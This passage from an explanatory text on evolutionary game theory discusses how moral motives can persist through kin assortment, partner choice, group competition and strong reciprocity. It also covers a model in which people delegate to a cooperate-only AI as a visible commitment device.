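The clearest source of assortment is family. Suppose a new moral attitude is rare, and each child takes after one parent, chosen at random. A child with the attitude almost certainly has only one parent who has it, and a sibling takes after that parent half the time, so σ is 1/2 between siblings. It is 1/4 between half-siblings. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, siblings who can randomize should cooperate with each other two thirds of the time, while half-siblings should not cooperate at all.

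In the donation game, where a person gives up c so that someone else gains b, cooperation spreads if σb is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives.

Assortment can also arise in groups of unrelated people. Alger and Weibull imagine business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher changes the ethics course in one class, which influences 40 of its 100 students. Students choose a classmate as their partner half the time, so an influenced student has about a 20% chance of partnering with another influenced student, while students from other classes have almost no chance of partnering with one. σ is therefore about 0.2, which is too low to produce any cooperation with our payoffs.

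The prediction is less attractive if people can see who belongs to which group. Between members of different classes, σ and the stable Kantian weight are both zero. Between classmates the weight is about 0.39, so they would cooperate roughly 40% of the time. The same person could also be quite moral in the family and quite selfish in the market. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that applying this to language, ethnicity or religion may be controversial.

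### A challenge to the Kantian result

*Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample to the theorem. Two people choose how much effort to put into a shared product, and σ is 1/2. If everyone has a Kantian weight of 1/2, each chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. Newcomers who toss a coin to choose either 1.45 or 1.55 earn about 3.751, so they can spread. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a relatively minor failure that can be repaired by restricting the preferences newcomers may have.

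Games that reward people for doing different things cause more trouble for the Kantians. Suppose only the higher of the two efforts counts, and each person gets four times that effort minus the square of their own. With σ still at 1/2, the Kantians spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average. Newcomers who choose either 0.5 or 2.5 by coin toss average 4.75. The Kantians do worse because they imagine the other person choosing the same effort. When two newcomers meet, they toss separate coins, so half the time one works hard and the other does very little, and they duplicate less effort.

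In a sequel, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) accept that the theorem holds as worded, but only because of a loophole. Alger and Weibull call a type stable if it earns more than rare newcomers in every equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium unless people can randomize. If the model rules out randomizing, a type counts as stable in these games without any comparison of payoffs.

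Allowing people to randomize can close the loophole in two ways. If Kantians still imagine the other person ending up with the same choice, altruists who put a weight of σ on the other person's payoff can invade whenever the two types behave differently. If Kantians instead imagine the other person using the same probabilities, no newcomer can do better than they do, but every equilibrium among such Kantians is also an equilibrium among these altruists.

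Alger and Weibull already use the second version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their result for this game stands, but it no longer supports the idea that assortment favours Kantian morality over altruism. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kantians with κ = σ and altruists with a = σ cooperate with the same probability, so they would be equally successful. O'Connor notes more generally that evolutionary models explain behaviour, and that any psychology that leads to the successful behaviour would suffice.

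Kantians keep a small advantage. With R = 4, P = 2 and σ = 0.6, altruists can get stuck in mutual defection, because cooperating with a defector is worth 3 to them and defecting 3.2. A few newcomers who always cooperated would earn 2.4 in that population, while the altruists earned 2. Kantians with a weight of 0.6 wouldn't get stuck, because they would value cooperating at 2.4 and defecting at 2.

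Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment combined with hidden preferences explains human morality. Assortment isn't peculiar to humans, since many animals recognize their kin and human groups differ genetically about as much as groups of other primates do. People also act morally towards unrelated strangers, with whom assortment is zero. And people are unusually good at working out what others want, which makes hidden preferences an odd assumption for humans. These objections count against assortment as a full explanation but don't affect the mathematics. Akdeniz and colleagues mention Frank's account of conscience as one alternative.

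### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull assume that people don't choose whom they meet. In practice, people avoid those who have cheated them and ask around before deciding whom to deal with. O'Connor cites an estimate that people spend 60 to 70% of their conversations on gossip and managing reputations.

Partner choice is a deliberate way to create assortment, and it has to create a lot. If half the population are cooperators and people meet at random, half of everyone's partners are cooperators. With our payoffs, cooperators earn more than defectors only if at least 71% of cooperators' partners are also cooperators, which means that at most 29% of defectors' partners are.

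But reputation depends on what people do, and a selfish person who wants good partners will behave well whenever others might hear about it. Selfish people then earn as much as moral people when others are watching, and more when nobody is. Partner choice therefore explains why cooperation survives better than it explains why moral motives do. A moral motive gains an advantage only if selfish people often misjudge when it is safe to cheat, or if others can tell that they are selfish.

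### Competition between groups

Moral people may earn less than their selfish neighbours and still become more common overall, if groups with many moral members do much better than groups with few. Take two groups of equal size whose members meet at random within their own group:

| Group | Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| Second | 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 |
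| Both together | 50% | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Defectors do better in each group, but cooperators do better overall, because most of them live in the group where most people cooperate. If each person has offspring in proportion to their payoff, the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 59%. This only works if the groups have very different shares of cooperators. If the shares were 80% and 20% instead, cooperators would earn 2.04 on average and defectors 2.28.

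The first group must also be able to grow at the second group's expense. If each group has room for only a fixed number of people, members compete only with their own neighbours, and the share of cooperators falls from 50% to about 43%. People gain no evolutionary advantage from cooperating with their neighbours if they also compete with those same neighbours for everything. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, and Akdeniz and colleagues stress that it applies to assortment in general.

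Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, apply group competition to what they call strong reciprocity, the disposition to follow a group's norms and punish people who break them, even at a cost to oneself. Strong reciprocators earn less than both selfish members who break the norms and members who follow the norms but leave the punishing to others. Bowles and Gintis simulated populations under conditions meant to resemble human life in the 100,000 years before farming. Strong reciprocators were very likely to spread even when rare at first, and all three types could persist together in substantial numbers.

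*Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* reports experiments in which people punish someone for defecting against a third person in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that kin selection, reciprocity, reputation and costly signalling cannot explain this behaviour as an advantageous trait, but that cultural competition between groups can. *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality* (Gintis, Henrich and colleagues, 2008) goes further and argues that ethical behaviour increased people's fitness in the distant past.

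The simulations show that this could have happened. Whether it did depends on how early human groups lived, fought and mixed, and there is little direct evidence of that. Biologists have been wary of such explanations since the 1960s, when John Maynard Smith's models helped to refute an earlier theory that animals evolve to sacrifice themselves for their group. Migration and intermarriage tend to make groups genetically alike, and in the figures above, the advantage disappears quickly as groups become more similar. Cultural competition is a more promising explanation, because a 2009 study by Bell, Richerson and McElreath found that human groups differ more in culture than in genes. Newcomers who adopt the local norms preserve these cultural differences, even if they bring different genes.

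### Delegating to an AI that cannot defect

Ao and Wu (November 2026) study a different way for hidden cooperators to reveal themselves. In their model, people meet at random and let an AI act for them. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can cooperate or defect. Before they act, both players see which kind of AI the other chose, but not the other's preferences. As before, the population consists of selfish people and conditional cooperators with a bonus for mutual cooperation.

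The moral AI solves the problem of mimics, since nobody can display it and still defect. Selfish people therefore don't want it. A conditional cooperator who uses it gives up the option to defect, but other conditional cooperators who see it will cooperate in return.

Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators with m = 3. Without the AI they would all defect, because 40% is below x* = 1/2, and everyone would earn 1. With it, 70% of them choose the moral AI. The rest keep an unconstrained one, and use it to cooperate with people who have the moral AI and to defect against everyone else. (If all of them chose the moral AI, everyone with an unconstrained one would be selfish, and giving up the option to defect would bring no benefit.) The material payoffs are then:

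| Type and choice of AI | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, moral AI | 28% | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators, unconstrained AI | 12% | 1.56 |
| Selfish people, unconstrained AI | 60% | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain the most, because they can exploit anyone who uses the moral AI. If preferences spread according to material success, the moral share of the population now starts to fall. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating, because the moral AI becomes less useful as the moral share falls, and fewer people choose it. Its users drop from 16% of the population when the moral share is 30% to 4% when it is 20%. At a moral share of 1/6, nobody chooses it any more, everyone defects again, and the decline stops.

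Without the AI, the conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, since selection can't act against a preference that never affects behaviour. The AI let their preference affect their behaviour, which exposed it to selection. The share of 1/6 is also where conditional cooperators stop cooperating as first movers, because using the moral AI amounts to visibly moving first.

Ao and Wu note that the argument applies beyond AI, to any visible commitment that binds one party and leaves the other free. They also consider imperfect commitments. If people see each other's choice of AI only half the time, the moral AI is less attractive, and the moral share stops falling at 1/3 instead of 1/6. If the moral AI fails 10% of the time and lets its user choose freely, it becomes slightly more attractive, and the moral share falls a little further, to about 15.5%.

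The most important exception arises when people can refuse to interact after seeing the other's AI. Suppose that refusal gives both a payoff lower than the 3 from mutual cooperation but higher than the 0 from being exploited. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would find no partners and earn less. Everyone therefore earns 3, and the share of moral people does not change.

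This outcome is possible but not certain. Suppose walking away gives a payoff of 0.5 and only 10% of people are conditional cooperators. In another equilibrium, all the conditional cooperators use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people use the unconstrained AI and defect against each other. The conditional cooperators then earn 0.75 on average, because they usually walk away, and the selfish people earn 0.95. The moral share can therefore fall even below 1/6. A right to refuse can protect moral motives but can't make them spread, because conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium.

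The model is not based on data and has no time scale. Preferences that spread through children or imitation may take generations to change, but people replace their software every few years, so the rules for using the technology could change many times before the share of people with moral preferences fell noticeably. The model's warning is more convincing as a point about design, because a device that makes its user cooperate with everyone leaves that user open to exploitation unless the user can also refuse partners.

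### What a population needs

If selfish people can keep benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating in return, moral motives survive only while nobody acts on them. The table gives the conditions under which these motives persist for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a bonus of m = 3 for conditional cooperators.

| Condition | What happens to the moral share |
|---|---|
| Hidden motives, random meetings, both move at once | Falls to 1/2 if conditional cooperators cooperate whenever they can, then stays there unused |
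| Motives visible to everyone | Grows from any starting point |
| Motives visible, but people can fake them at a cost of k | Safe from mimics if k is above 2; settles at k − 1 if k is between 1.5 and 2 |
| Assortment σ, with people who always cooperate or always defect | Cooperators spread when rare if σ is above 1/3, and keep out defectors if σ is above 1/2 |
| Two equal groups, 90% and 10% cooperators | Rises at first if the more cooperative group can grow, and falls if group sizes are fixed |
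| Visible commitment to cooperate, no right to refuse | Falls to 1/6 |
| Visible commitment to cooperate, with a right to refuse | Can hold at any level if everyone commits and refuses those who don't, but may still fall |
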